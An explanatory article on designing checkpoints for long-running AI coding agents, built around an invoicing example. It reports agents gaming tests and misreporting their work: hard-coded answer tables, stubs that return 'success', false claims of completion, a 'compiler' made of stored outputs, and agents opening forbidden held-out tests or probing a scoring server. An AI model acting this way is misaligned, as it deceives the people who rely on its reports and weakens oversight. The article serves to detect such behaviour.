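# Checkpoint Designs That Resist Deferred or Faked Work

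## Checkpoints, deferred work and faked work

An AI coding agent is a language model with tools for reading files, running commands and editing code. A person can give it a task and come back later for the result. Such tasks now run for hours, sometimes days. A checkpoint (or gate) is a point in a long task at which a person, another model or an automatic script examines the work and either accepts it or sends it back. A milestone is the piece of work examined at one checkpoint.

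*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes how the activity of a long-running agent outgrows what its user can follow, with the evidence scattered over messages, tool results and intermediate files. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that people who cannot approve each action need defined points at which to intervene, and checkpoints provide them. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agent systems, lists approval before a consequential action, review after the work, and a halt when a warning signal appears. Milestone checks are mostly reviews after the work, in which an examiner looks at the result of one stage before the next begins.

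The examiner usually has test results, the agent's written report, perhaps a demonstration, and some of the code. These are only indirect evidence that the software meets its requirements, so an agent can pass with missing or faked work if the evidence looks right. Six techniques make that harder: held-out acceptance tests, which check the same requirements but are never shown to the agent; mutation testing, which plants small faults in a program to see whether its tests detect them; property-based testing, which checks general rules on many generated inputs; demonstrations of working functionality; random, in-depth audits of single milestones; and reviewers who know the signs of unfinished work.

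### An invoicing program in five milestones

Suppose a small company asks an agent for an invoicing program. The first milestone imports orders from a file, the second computes their totals, the third stores the invoices in a database, the fourth exports them for the accountant, and the fifth handles refunds. To compute a total, the program must add up quantity times unit price over all lines, subtract any discount, and then add 20% tax. The company supplies three sample orders and some visible tests, meaning tests the agent can read or run while it works.

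| Order | Lines | Discount | Correct total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1001 | 2 × 10.00 | none | 24.00 |
| 1002 | 1 × 50.00 and 3 × 5.00 | none | 78.00 |
| 1003 | 4 × 25.00 | 10% | 108.00 |

The agent does milestones one, three and four properly. For the other two it writes this:

```python
def compute_total(order):
    totals = {1001: 24.00, 1002: 78.00, 1003: 108.00}
    return totals.get(order.id, 0.00)

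def refund(invoice_id, amount):
    return "success"
```

The first function looks up the answer for each sample order and returns zero for everything else, without doing any arithmetic. The second is a stub, a placeholder with the right name and inputs but no real implementation, so it moves no money and leaves the invoice unchanged.

At the second checkpoint, the examiner runs three visible tests, one for each sample order, and all three pass. The agent reports "Totals implemented, all tests passing", but only the part about the tests is true. At the fifth checkpoint, the visible test requests a refund on order 1001 and passes because the reply is "success". An examiner who looks only at the visible tests and the report has no reason to send either milestone back.

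The damage shows up in milestones that are sound. The first real customer order gets a total of 0.00, the storage code from milestone three saves that zero, and the export code from milestone four passes it to the accountant.

### What counts as deferred or faked

Deferred work is required work that is missing from a milestone the agent presents as complete. Faked work produces the evidence needed to pass a check without the function the check is meant to verify.

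The lookup table is faked work because it returns the three right answers but cannot compute any others. The refund stub is both deferred and faked, since the refund code is missing and the stub returns the "success" reply that the test checks for. A refund function that stops with a "not implemented" error while the report lists refunds as done would be purely deferred work. In that case only the report is false, and anyone who tries a refund finds out immediately.

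"Presents as complete" includes handing in a milestone without mentioning a gap in the work. Otherwise, an agent could escape the definition by leaving refunds out of its report. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, distinguish between admitting a gap, omitting it, and claiming outright that the work is complete. Only admitting the gap warns the examiner.

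In declared partial work, some required work is missing, and the agent says what is missing in the material that the examiner receives. This is not deferred work, though it may still fail the checkpoint. *LoLBench* (2026), a benchmark of large software changes, tells its judges to treat a coherent, well-tested subset of a task as a flawed plan, because a subset cannot satisfy the whole. The declaration lets the examiner decide knowing what is missing. The instructions to the coding agent in *SWE-Clar* (2026) warn that passing the public checks does not establish that every requirement is met, and ask the agent to "honestly identify anything unfinished" before delivery. *A-JIT* (2026) builds the declaration into the programming language, Bosque, through a "hole" expression that marks code as incomplete so that tools can find it. The expression can also carry the expected inputs and outputs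 of the missing part.

An honest mistake is a real attempt at the required function that behaves wrongly. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an example. A developer asked an agent to repair a program that was failing because database tables did not exist. The agent added code to create the tables and reported that they would now exist in time. The same errors came back because every block of database commands began with a comment, and the code discarded blocks that did. The report was false, but the code was a real attempt at the job, and none of it was written just to pass a check. In the invoicing program, a formula that adds tax before subtracting a fixed discount would also be an honest mistake.

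Technical debt is different again. *A Practical Guide to Establishing Technical Debt Management* (2026) cites the usual research definition, which covers constructs that are "expedient in the short term" and make later changes costlier or impossible. If the agent had written the calculation correctly but copied the 20% tax rate into five files, the milestone would be complete because the totals would be right, but the code would carry debt because a rate change would mean editing all five files. The literature also uses the term more loosely. *TODO* (2026), a study of code comments that admit problems in AI-generated code, classifies 17 of 81 comments as "requirement debt" and another 17 as "test debt", meaning testing that the developer put off. At a checkpoint, if the missing part belongs to the milestone's requirements, the milestone is incomplete even if the missing part is called debt.

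Some cases are harder to place.

Whether a refund stub with the comment "TODO: connect to payment provider" is declared partial work or deferred work depends on the report as well as the code. If the report lists refunds as not yet connected, the stub is declared partial work. If the report lists them as finished, the stub is deferred work despite the comment, because the examiner may never open the file.

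A stub that returns "success" is worse than one with a TODO, because other code will proceed as if the operation had succeeded. Such a stub can still be legitimate, since programmers routinely use stand-ins for outside services during testing. One would be fine if milestone five had required only a refund screen, with the payment connection to come later. It becomes faked work when the requirement is a working refund.

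A solution that handles only common inputs is harder to classify. Suppose the agent writes the real formula but no code for discounts. If discounts are in the requirements and the report doesn't mention the gap, the discount part is deferred. If there is discount code and it miscalculates, that is a mistake. If the requirements never mentioned discounts, nothing is missing. And if the solution works on the test inputs and few others, it is faked. In practice, common inputs and test inputs can be hard to tell apart. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, had the same problem when classifying solutions to programming puzzles, and kept a separate "heuristic" label for code whose generality nobody could fully verify but which showed no sign of being built around the tests. That seems the right default, because narrowness alone is weak evidence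 of faking, much weaker than a match between the inputs that work and the inputs in the tests.

None of these definitions refers to what the agent intended. An examiner can tell from the code whether refunds exist. It is harder to tell whether the agent meant to deceive anyone, because that depends on what happened inside the model, and the reasoning text that might show it is often unavailable. For example, the judges in *LoLBench* are told that one agent's reasoning is hidden or encrypted. Smyth and colleagues define overclaiming by comparing the agent's final response with the record of its actions, which they note "requires no inference about intent". Gomez likewise classified reward hacking (passing the tests without solving the problem) by what the agent did, partly because one can set such a rule before seeing any results.

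Gomez's rule is not quite the one above, however. It counts every edit to the test files as hacking, and in 70 of the 95 episodes with such edits in the main experiment the agent's solution was in fact correct. A correct solution is not faked work, whatever happened to the tests, because the function is there. (The examiner has still lost a trustworthy test.)

Because the label leaves out intent, an agent that overlooked the discount rule gets the same label as one that deliberately skipped it. This hardly matters for deciding whether to accept a milestone, since the repair is the same, but someone deciding whether to trust the agent with the next project would want to know which it was.

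### Evidence from real use

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), Tang, Chen and colleagues analysed 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents from 1,639 software repositories, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. They counted a problem only when the developer visibly corrected the agent or objected. A language model extracted 29,896 candidate episodes from the logs, and a second pass removed those the quoted conversation did not support, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% of them genuine.

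Inaccurate self-reporting appeared in 22.58% of the episodes, or roughly 3,600. It was the third most common problem, after breaking an explicit instruction (38%) and misreading what the developer wanted (27%); an episode can have several labels. Typically, the agent said that a feature, test run or deployment had succeeded, and the developer's next message showed otherwise. The share was higher in command-line sessions (26.7%) than in code editors (20.4%). Developers tend to delegate larger pieces of work on the command line, and checkpoints matter most for such work. The agent corrected itself unprompted in only 3% of the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution.

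The 22.58% is a share of problems, not of sessions. That share rose over time while the overall rate of problems fell, so false reports may not have become more frequent. The logs could also miss false reports, because they contain only what developers noticed. The refund stub would enter this dataset only if somebody tried a refund during the session and complained.

Nor is every inaccurate report a case of deferred or faked work, as the database repair shows. Yang and colleagues went through part of the same material and sorted 339 claims that the agent itself later conceded were wrong or unsupported. Of these, 69.3% overstated success, sometimes alongside genuine edits and passing checks. (In a separate sample of 435 work reports, 37% contained at least one unfaithful claim.)

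Experiments can measure deferred or faked work more directly, because the experimenter knows what was left undone. Smyth and colleagues asked twelve models to review sets of files small enough to fit in each model's working memory, so a complete review was feasible. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent still deferred part of the work by failing to open every file. A file counted as opened if a single distinctive line of it reached the model. In 80.4% of the incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. How often agents misreport their work depends a lot on the setting, though. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) found false claims of success in 45–48% of failed runs in some parts of a benchmark, but in only 3% in another part.

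*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) examines faked work similar to the refund stub. It tested agents on small, purpose-built repositories whose tests needed a software package that the agents had no legitimate way of getting, for instance because it was on a private server and they had no password. The correct outcome was to report that the setup could not work. With no rule against substitutes, agents in one setup system, SetupX, got the tests to pass in all 16 runs, which was possible only by inventing a replacement or changing the tests. With an explicit prohibition in the prompt, this fell to 15 of 24 runs. The systems mostly still recorded such runs as successes. The results show that a passing test suite can easily hide a missing component, but because the tasks were impossible, they are weak evidence of how often agents fake work that they could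 have done.

### What happens to work built on top

When a checkpoint wrongly accepts a milestone, the next milestone is built on faulty work. Cuadron and Gupta (2026) measured the effect of this in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*. They assembled 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each request was for a change that the project's developers had once made. Ten agents worked through the chains, starting a fresh conversation for each request with the code left from the previous one. After each submission, a separate grader ran hidden tests, taken from the developers' own, for all requests so far. The agent never learned the result, and the next request followed regardless.

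On average, the agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time and 51% of chains, counting a chain as complete if the final code passed every hidden test. In 39% of chains, no request failed at any point. Ordinary compounding accounts for most of the drop in clean chains, since if each request fails independently 5% of the time, about 36% of twenty-request chains (0.95<sup>20</sup>) will have no failure. Testing whether bad foundations do extra harm requires a controlled comparison, and Cuadron and Gupta ran several.

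They first asked whether agents' code is simply a worse base than human code. An agent attempted the same next request on two versions of a project: one where developers had written the earlier changes, and one where the agent had written them, with retries until every change passed its hidden tests. Across eleven models, the difference in success ranged from 3.6 percentage points worse on agent code to 0.8 points better, with an average loss of about one point. Checked agent code is nearly as good to build on as human code. (This holds for projects where the agent could produce a passing base at all; for each of the eleven models, at least 40 of the 140 projects never got that far.)

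Then they let the agent continue from a request it had submitted as complete but that had failed the hidden tests. The table gives the share of next requests that failed their own tests, excluding failures carried over from the earlier request.

| Model | After checked work | After one unnoticed miss | Same requests as after a miss, on the developers' code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.8% | 21.8% | 13.1% |
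| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3% | 28.5% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6% | 25.0% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.6 | 16.9% | 30.4% | not run |
| GLM-5.2 | 11.9% | 29.3% | not run |

On average, the failure rate of the next request is about 18 points higher after an unnoticed miss. Part of this gap arises because misses cluster in difficult stretches of a project, where the next request tends to be hard too. The last column corrects for this with a comparison in which the agent gets the same requests on the developers' code. The remaining gap is 9 points for Claude Fable 5, 15 for GPT-6 Astra and 19 for Kimi K3, and the uncertainty interval for Fable 5 includes zero. Unnoticed misses therefore make the next request more likely to fail for at least two of the three models, though for two models the effect is smaller than the raw comparison suggests.

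Most of the failed requests did not involve faked or deferred work. A model labelled all 4,787 of them and classed about one in seven as leaving part of the specification unimplemented, which is deferred work by the definition above. The most common agent error was breaking something that had worked before. In 795 cases, a second model re-ran the code and confirmed that the hidden test was stricter than the specification or conflicted with it, so the agent was arguably not at fault. The experiment is therefore about accepted bad work in general. There is little reason to expect faked work to be easier to build on, because the export code in the invoicing program receives a zero either way.

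The agents ran tests before 97% of submissions, and 59% of the misses came after a passing run. Submissions that followed a passing run failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions. An examiner therefore learns almost nothing from an agent's report that all its tests pass.

A fresh session is a poor substitute for a checkpoint, because a later agent often fails to fix unfinished work that it inherits. *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a task together with code that an earlier agent had submitted as complete although it still failed hidden tests. The new agent received the original request and no hint that anything was wrong. On a set of repository tasks, success rates were 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points lower than when the same agents started from scratch. In 58.9–88.2% of the failed runs, exactly the same tests were failing at the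 end as at the beginning. One agent reviewed the inherited changes, ran the package's tests and submitted without changing a file, though it made all 11 failing tests pass when it started the same task from scratch.

A timely check helps. When Cuadron and Gupta told agents only that verification had failed and allowed one repair attempt, the agents fixed 29–45% of the failed requests. The next request failed 3–12% of the time after a successful repair, compared with 23–31% after an unsuccessful one. Part of that difference probably arises because the repaired cases were easier. Giving the message after every failed request raised the average completion of whole chains from 51% to 59%, but it also increased the number of chains in which a working feature broke along the way.

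### Catch rate and false alarms

Comparing checkpoint designs requires two numbers. The catch rate is the share of deferred or faked milestones that a check flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound milestones that it wrongly flags as deferred or faked. In the invoicing program, two milestones are deferred or faked and three are sound. The checkpoint based on visible tests and the report catches neither of the two and raises no false alarms. An examiner who rejects everything catches both but raises three false alarms.

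Either number can look good while the check is worthless. Cuadron and Gupta had ten models review finished implementations, half of them wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 23% of the wrong ones and 8% of the correct ones. GPT-6 Astra rejected 60% of the wrong ones, which sounds far better until one sees that it also rejected 58% of the correct ones, about what a coin weighted towards rejection would do. (These implementations were wrong in any way at all, so the figures illustrate the two measures and are not catch rates for faked work in particular.)

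How far a check's flags can be trusted also depends on how common bad work is. If 10 of 100 milestones are deferred or faked, a check that catches 80% of bad milestones and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones will flag 8 bad milestones and 9 sound ones. More than half of its flags are wrong, and 2 bad milestones still pass.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what follows it. In a further experiment, Cuadron and Gupta rejected correct submissions at random and told the agent to repair them. The work still passed after about 98% of these repairs. Rejecting one in ten correct submissions lowered chain completion by at most 2 points, while rejecting half of them erased most of the gain from checking.

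## Held-out acceptance tests

An acceptance test checks finished software against its requirements. Someone other than the agent writes the held-out tests from the requirements and stores them on a machine the agent cannot reach. The agent builds the milestone from the requirements and the visible tests, and the examiner runs the held-out tests only after the agent submits the code. The held-out tests add no requirements, so code that meets the requirements should pass them, and code that merely reproduces the answers in the visible tests should fail.

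The usual measure is the gap between the two results:

gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

A milestone that passes all its visible tests and 60% of the held-out ones has a gap of 40 percentage points. A small gap is a good sign only if the held-out pass rate is high, because a program that fails every test has a gap of zero.

For the totals milestone of the invoicing program, the company might hold out four orders.

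| Held-out order | Lines | Discount | Correct total | Lookup table returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 3 × 10.00 | none | 36.00 | 0.00 |
| 2002 | 1 × 20.00 and 2 × 15.00 | 10% | 54.00 | 0.00 |
| 2003 | 5 × 8.00 | none | 48.00 | 0.00 |
| 2004 | no lines | none | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The lookup table passes all three visible tests and one of these four, because zero happens to be right for an empty order. The gap between its two pass rates is 75 points, and the examiner sends the milestone back.

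The refund stub is harder to catch. If the company's held-out tests repeat the visible refund test on orders 1002 and 1003, the stub returns "success" both times and passes, so the gap is zero. A test that refunds order 1001, exports the invoices and checks for the refund in the accountant's file would expose the stub, provided the requirements say that the export lists refunds. Held-out tests therefore have to be secret and also exercise something that the visible tests leave out.

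### Holding back a random sample

The easiest way to get a held-out suite is to hide part of an existing one. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) did this with 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. It removed a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and left the rest in a file that the agent could read and edit. The agents were not told about the removed tests. Three coding agents running 2025 models attempted every problem: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

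Fourteen solutions passed the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. Human reviewers classified seven of them as reward hacking, mostly hard-coded answers, and three as heuristics, meaning shortcuts that work on many inputs without solving the problem in general. The other four were real attempts that each failed exactly one held-out test, three because they were too slow and one because it missed an edge case. It was fair to reject these four because they did not fully work, but their failures did not prove faking.

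Three heuristic solutions, all by Claude Code, passed every test. One heuristic in the study worked through all the possibilities for small inputs and returned zero for large ones. If zero is the right answer to most large inputs in the suite, it is also right for most of the hidden ones, because a random sample of the suite has the same gaps in coverage. If only one test in the whole suite would expose a shortcut, that test has at most a 30% chance of being hidden. Otherwise, the agent sees the failure and can add a special case for it.

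In the published counts for the 145 problems whose tests were sound, eight solutions passed the visible tests without solving the problem, and the held-out tests caught five of them. About 270 correct or honestly attempted solutions also passed the visible tests, and the held-out tests flagged the four mentioned above. The false-alarm rate is very low, but eight cases are too few to estimate the catch rate reliably.

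The held-out tests added little to another check in the same study, a model judge, which is a language model that reads the problem and the final code and classifies the solution as legitimate, heuristic or reward hacking. On the problems with sound tests, GPT-5 as judge missed none of the confirmed cases and wrongly flagged one legitimate solution. GPT-4.1 made no errors, while the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo missed four cases. The judge also flagged the three heuristics that had passed every test, which led the reviewers to examine them.

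Gabor and colleagues had only 12 confirmed cases for comparing judges. They read all the flagged solutions but only some of the rest, so a hack that every method missed could have gone uncounted. On the nine problems with faulty or arbitrary tests, GPT-5 missed two cases and wrongly flagged two, though most of these were debatable. Contest solutions are also short, and the researchers expect judges to do worse on large codebases, which a five-milestone invoicing program more closely resembles.

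Held-out tests are therefore still useful as a first filter. No hard-coded solution passed all of them on the problems with sound tests. They usually cost less to run than a judge, and a persuasive comment in the code cannot change their result. A milestone that fails them can go back to the agent before anyone reads it.

### Tests that combine specified features

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses newly written held-out tests instead of hiding existing ones. Its 30 tasks range from a JSON parser, with a reference solution of about 1,500 lines, to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. Each visible test checks one feature, and the held-out tests combine those features as a user would. In the database task, for example, separate visible tests cover joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, while a held-out query may need all three. The specification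 already requires these combinations. Each task has a reference solution that passes both suites, so the held-out tests can be passed.

Every model scored close to full marks on the visible tests, but the held-out scores differed widely. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, had a gap of roughly 43 to 48 points between the two, depending on how the surrounding program chose among its attempts. The gap grew with code size, by 28 points for every tenfold increase according to the paper's abstract. The body gives 27 and specifies that this is the growth of the 90th percentile, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed. Code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), but the worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000.

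In the most blatant case, Codex wrote a C "compiler" that was a larger version of the lookup table in the invoicing example. Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, a standard compiler already installed on the machine, and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. The "compiler" looked up each input in the table and produced a program that printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

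Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search program around the agent discarded it because the table had a higher visible score. Having an agent produce several versions of a milestone and keeping the one that passes the most tests is the same kind of selection.

In the database task, agents often wrote separate code for each kind of query, and each piece passed its own tests. But the pieces shared no record of which columns existed. A query that joined employees to departments and then grouped by department failed because the grouping code could not find the joined column. One such database passed 100% of the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones.

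An obvious remedy is to show the agent some combination tests too, but Zhao and colleagues got mixed results when they tried this with the held-out suite fixed. On the database task the gap fell from 35 points to 9, though that suite has only 11 held-out tests, so each is worth about nine points. On the C compiler task the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it barely changed. More visible tests seem to help when an agent could have built the combination but had no prompt to do so, and to help much less when the combination is beyond its ability.

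The same team also tested Claude's C Compiler, a 186,000-line program that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision and not for their benchmark. Its development targeted the GCC torture suite, more than 900 C programs for finding faults in compilers, and it passes all of them. On the benchmark, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Almost the whole gap came from 61 held-out tests that check whether a compiler rejects invalid programs, such as one that passes three arguments to a function that takes two. Claude's compiler accepted many of these programs without reporting an error. The torture suite checks only that valid programs produce the right output, so it had given the agent no reason to write code that rejects invalid ones.

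The 83.3% pass rate probably overstates how well the compiler does on unseen tests. Of the 299 supposedly held-out tests, 150 come from the torture suite, which was not held out for this compiler. If it passed all 150, it passed only about 66% of the other 149.

For the invoicing program, the held-out tests should cover what the software must refuse as well as what it must do. If the requirements forbid refunds larger than the invoice, one test should attempt a refund of 500.00 on order 1001 and check that nothing changes. Even a good suite tests only the submission it runs on, so an agent can pass hidden tests with a throwaway demo that it never connects to the real system.

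### Whether a gap means gaming

Zhao and colleagues call their measure the "reward hacking gap" and treat any positive value as a sign that the agent has gamed the visible tests. A serious objection is that combining features is harder than implementing them one by one, so an agent that tries honestly but falls slightly short would also produce a gap.

Much of the researchers' own evidence suggests that the gaps came from limited skill. Weaker models had larger gaps. The researchers classified few failures as deliberate exploits and most of the rest as unconnected features or missed edge cases. They also state that the database failure was not deliberate. If agents had neglected combinations only because no visible test covered them, adding such tests should have closed the gap far more often than it did.

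In *BackendForge*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build 56 backend services, which store an application's data and answer requests. The agents got a written specification and a formal list of permitted requests and responses, but no tests to overfit. The team scored the services with 7,250 hidden tests, then scored them again after adding 640 more. The share of services that passed every test fell from 58.9% to 17.9% for Claude Opus 4.7, and from 55.4% to 28.6% for GPT-5.5.

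The size of that drop is partly due to the scoring, since one failed test fails the whole service, and partly due to the choice of added tests, each of which had already exposed a fault in the reference solution. Even so, scores can clearly drop a lot between an easier suite and a harder one without any gaming.

Some gaming is still real. The compiler table is one example. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of how to reward coding agents, describes a subtler one, in which an agent repairing the date library Carbon added a branch to the code to suit the configuration in a visible test. The branch may or may not be right for other configurations. A reader of the code could reasonably call it either overfitting or a clumsy attempt at the requirement.

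So the objection is mostly right, and nobody should report a gap as a rate of cheating. The cause of the gap hardly affects the decision at a checkpoint, since the company has to send back a database that fails two thirds of realistic queries either way. But it does affect what the company does next. If the agent lacks the skill, the company can split the milestone or give that part to a person. If the agent memorized the tests, the company should also recheck the milestones it has already accepted. Reading the code of one rejected milestone will often reveal the cause, since a 2,900-line table of stored answers is easy to distinguish from a compiler.

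### How a held-out suite wears out

Each time an agent submits work and learns the result, it also learns something about the hidden tests. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) describes this leak in machine-learning competitions. Citing work by Blum and Hardt, it says the leak grows in proportion to the number of submissions and shrinks as the test set gets larger, which is why organizers limit how often each participant can submit.

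This can happen even if the agent never sees the tests. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent running GLM-5.2 that had built legitimate classifiers and then had to choose the score above which each would raise a flag. It wrote a script that sent candidate thresholds one at a time to the scoring server and kept whichever performed best on the hidden data. After 128 calls, the thresholds were fitted to that test set, which accounted for much of the reported advantage over earlier methods.

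Detailed failure messages leak far more per submission. Suppose the examiner rejects the invoicing agent's totals milestone and forwards the test output, which reads "order 2001: expected 36.00, got 0.00". The agent adds an entry for order 2001 to its table and resubmits. The next two failure messages let it add orders 2002 and 2003 the same way. On the fourth submission, the table passes the entire held-out suite without doing any arithmetic. If the output lists all the failures at once, the second submission passes.

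Fawcett (2026), in *Rebuild Dossier*, found by accident that a held-out test can leak its answers through its error messages. His tool extracts a specification from an existing web application and has an agent rebuild the application from it. In one small test application, a held-out test checked that a page contained certain text. The agent was supposed to run the held-out suite once, at the end. In seven of the nine valid runs, it ran the suite five or more times, and all seven passed. In the other two, it ran the suite once, as instructed, and failed with placeholder text on the page. The error message for a failed test printed the complete expected text, so an agent could copy the answer without opening the test file. Fawcett's leak detector missed this in most runs because it searched the output for the name of the test folder, not for the expected answers.

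The test was unfair as well as leaky, because the specification did not contain the page's text and an agent that followed the rules could not pass. Fawcett added the text to the specification, and all eight valid runs then passed. In a later correction, he notes that this change did not keep agents away from the tests, and that they still ran the held-out suite two to five times.

Tests are not held out if the agent can open them, even when its instructions forbid it. In another of Fawcett's experiments, the held-out tests sat in a folder that agents were told to leave alone until all the visible tests passed. One agent looked early, and after its visible tests had passed, it wrote four files that only the held-out tests called for. It then passed all 12 held-out tests, while two other runs under the same conditions passed three and none. Fawcett worked alone with small samples and has since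 corrected several other claims in the report, so the frequencies mean little, but the mechanism is simple enough that one clear case is convincing.

A rejected agent still needs some information to repair its work. The least informative reply is a bare pass or fail. Guo and colleagues let one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, request such a verdict while it worked, with no detail beyond whether the failure came while building the service, starting it or testing it. The number of services that passed every test rose from 2 to 7 out of 56. With so little information per request, the agent could hardly have memorized answers, so the improvement was probably genuine, though small. In one case the agent received nine failures in a row, ran out of ideas and submitted the broken service anyway.

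A more helpful reply gives one counterexample: the input, what the program did, and the requirement it broke. The examiner keeps the test code and the other tests private. Because each counterexample reveals one case, the examiner should then treat that test as visible and replace it for the next round. For the invoicing program, the examiner might tell the agent about order 2001 and hold out a new order instead. An agent that writes the formula will pass the new order, while one that extends its table will fail again. Limiting submissions and reserving a few tests for final acceptance also help keep some tests unseen. Generating fresh inputs for every run, as property-based testing does, helps too because the agent has no fixed list of answers to collect.

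### Who writes the tests

If the agent that wrote the code also writes its acceptance tests, the tests may be wrong or incomplete in the same places as the code. An agent that misreads "10% discount" as "10.00 off" will write tests that expect 10.00 off, and they will pass. Hiding the tests from the agent does not prevent this if another copy of the agent wrote them after reading the code.

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) sets out conditions under which tests are independent evidence. It adapts an existing standard for checking critical software to a setting where a coding agent is the builder and another model is the verifier.

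- The builder's own tests never count as sufficient evidence for acceptance.
- The verifier writes its first set of tests from the specification alone, and nobody changes them once it has seen the code.
- The tests stay hidden from the builder, which receives only counterexamples.
- The verifier reports faults but does not repair them, since a verifier that repairs code becomes a second builder.
- The verifier does not share the builder's conversation, notes or files.
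- The builder cannot start, configure or stop the verifier.
- Nobody rewards the verifier for the builder's success.

The last two conditions are easy to break without noticing. If the coding agent launches a second agent to test its work, the coding agent writes the tester's instructions and can stop the tester when the results look bad. If a team judges its verifier by how quickly milestones pass, the verifier has the same incentive as the builder.

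Sion and April tested part of this scheme on three small Python services, each with ten written requirements. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built every service and wrote its own tests. Another instance of the same model, starting from a fresh conversation, then wrote tests from the specification and added more after reading the code. The researchers compared the two sets of tests on 46 versions of the services, each with one deliberate fault that the visible tests did not catch. Over five runs per service, the builder's tests caught 85.1% of the faults and the fresh verifier's tests caught 95.4%. The verifier did better on 11 faults, the builder did better on one, and they tied on 34.

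In the faults that made the difference, the builder had handled a subtle case correctly but had never tested it. In one service, a key that prevents duplicate payments had to belong to the user, not to the login session. The builder's code got this right every time, but its tests didn't cover the case, so a later change could have broken the rule without any test failing.

GPT-5.5, a verifier from another provider, caught 85.1%, no better than the builder's own tests. This is weak evidence against mixing providers, because the experiment compared only one pair of models and the result may reflect GPT-5.5's ability rather than its provider. The experiment does suggest that a fresh conversation is worth using even with the same model.

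The experiment could not measure how often held-out tests catch faked work, because there was none. The finished program passed both the visible and the hidden tests in all 15 runs, so there was no gap between the two pass rates. The services were small, the specifications were precise and the builder was stronger than the models in the earlier benchmarks. A held-out suite may find little under those conditions. Zhao and colleagues found large gaps with much bigger programs and older models, but the available experiments do not show whether the program's size or the model matters more.

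Verifiers that wrote tests before seeing the code also raised at least one question about the specification in 91.1% of runs. One example was whether an empty key was valid, which the researchers had left open on purpose and the builder had never asked about. Such questions are most useful before the work starts, which is a good reason to write a milestone's held-out suite before the agent begins work on that milestone.

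### Tests that reject valid work

A held-out test can be wrong, and the agent cannot see it to object in advance. In Sion and April's experiment, between 0.7% and 2.3% of the verifier's tests demanded something that the specification did not require. That sounds harmless, but a milestone usually has to pass every test. If 1% of tests are wrong and a suite has 60 of them, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.99<sup>60</sup>, or about 45%. In the experiment, the combined suite of the same-model verifier would have blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 runs. (The original count was 14, but most of those came from a fault in the program that ran the tests.)

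Models do much worse when they have to write a complete acceptance check by themselves. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models the instructions for 222 tasks and asked for a program for each task that would accept any valid solution and reject invalid ones. It then ran the programs on 4,993 hidden solutions, including unusual but valid ones and deliberate attempts to cheat. Depending on the model, the programs rejected 79–96% of the invalid solutions but accepted only 21–70% of the valid ones. On tasks that involved changing code, average acceptance was 40.2%.

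The high rejection rates are partly misleading. In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed in detail, 88–96% of the wrongly rejected solutions came from programs that rejected every solution they received for a task.

The cause was often a condition that the task never stated. In one banking task, the model's list of allowed tools omitted a permitted read-only query, so the program rejected all nine valid solutions, which each used that query. In a task about repairing the web framework Django, the program rejected valid repairs made in a file that the model had not accounted for.

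The models tested their programs, but the tests could not reveal these mistakes. The researchers examined 16 faulty programs. For eight, the model had tried only solutions that fitted its mistaken assumption. For the other eight, it had never got a correct solution to pass and submitted the program anyway. Yin and colleagues recommend trying several different valid solutions on an acceptance check before relying on it, although they did not measure how much this helps.

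Tests written by people have the same problem. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used benchmark whose hidden tests come from real software projects, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some tests require details that the instructions never mention, and some check so little that incomplete work passes. In one task, the instructions showed a line of text beginning with a single space, but the hidden test required two, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail. The original developers had written many of these tests to check one particular change, not to judge every possible way of making it.

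Guo and colleagues guarded against this by requiring every hidden test to have a basis in the written specification. For example, if it is unspecified whether deleting a missing record is an error, no test may require either behavior. A reviewing model removed 113 proposed tests under this rule, and the reference solution had to pass all the remaining tests.

Tests for the invoicing program need the same care. An order for one item at 0.42 with a 10% discount comes to 0.45 if the program rounds only at the end, and 0.46 if it also rounds after the discount. Unless the requirements say when to round, a held-out test that accepts only 0.45 will reject some correct programs. The company can settle the rule before work begins or leave the case out of the suite. It can also run the suite on two or three correct programs that handle such details differently, which should reveal unintended requirements.

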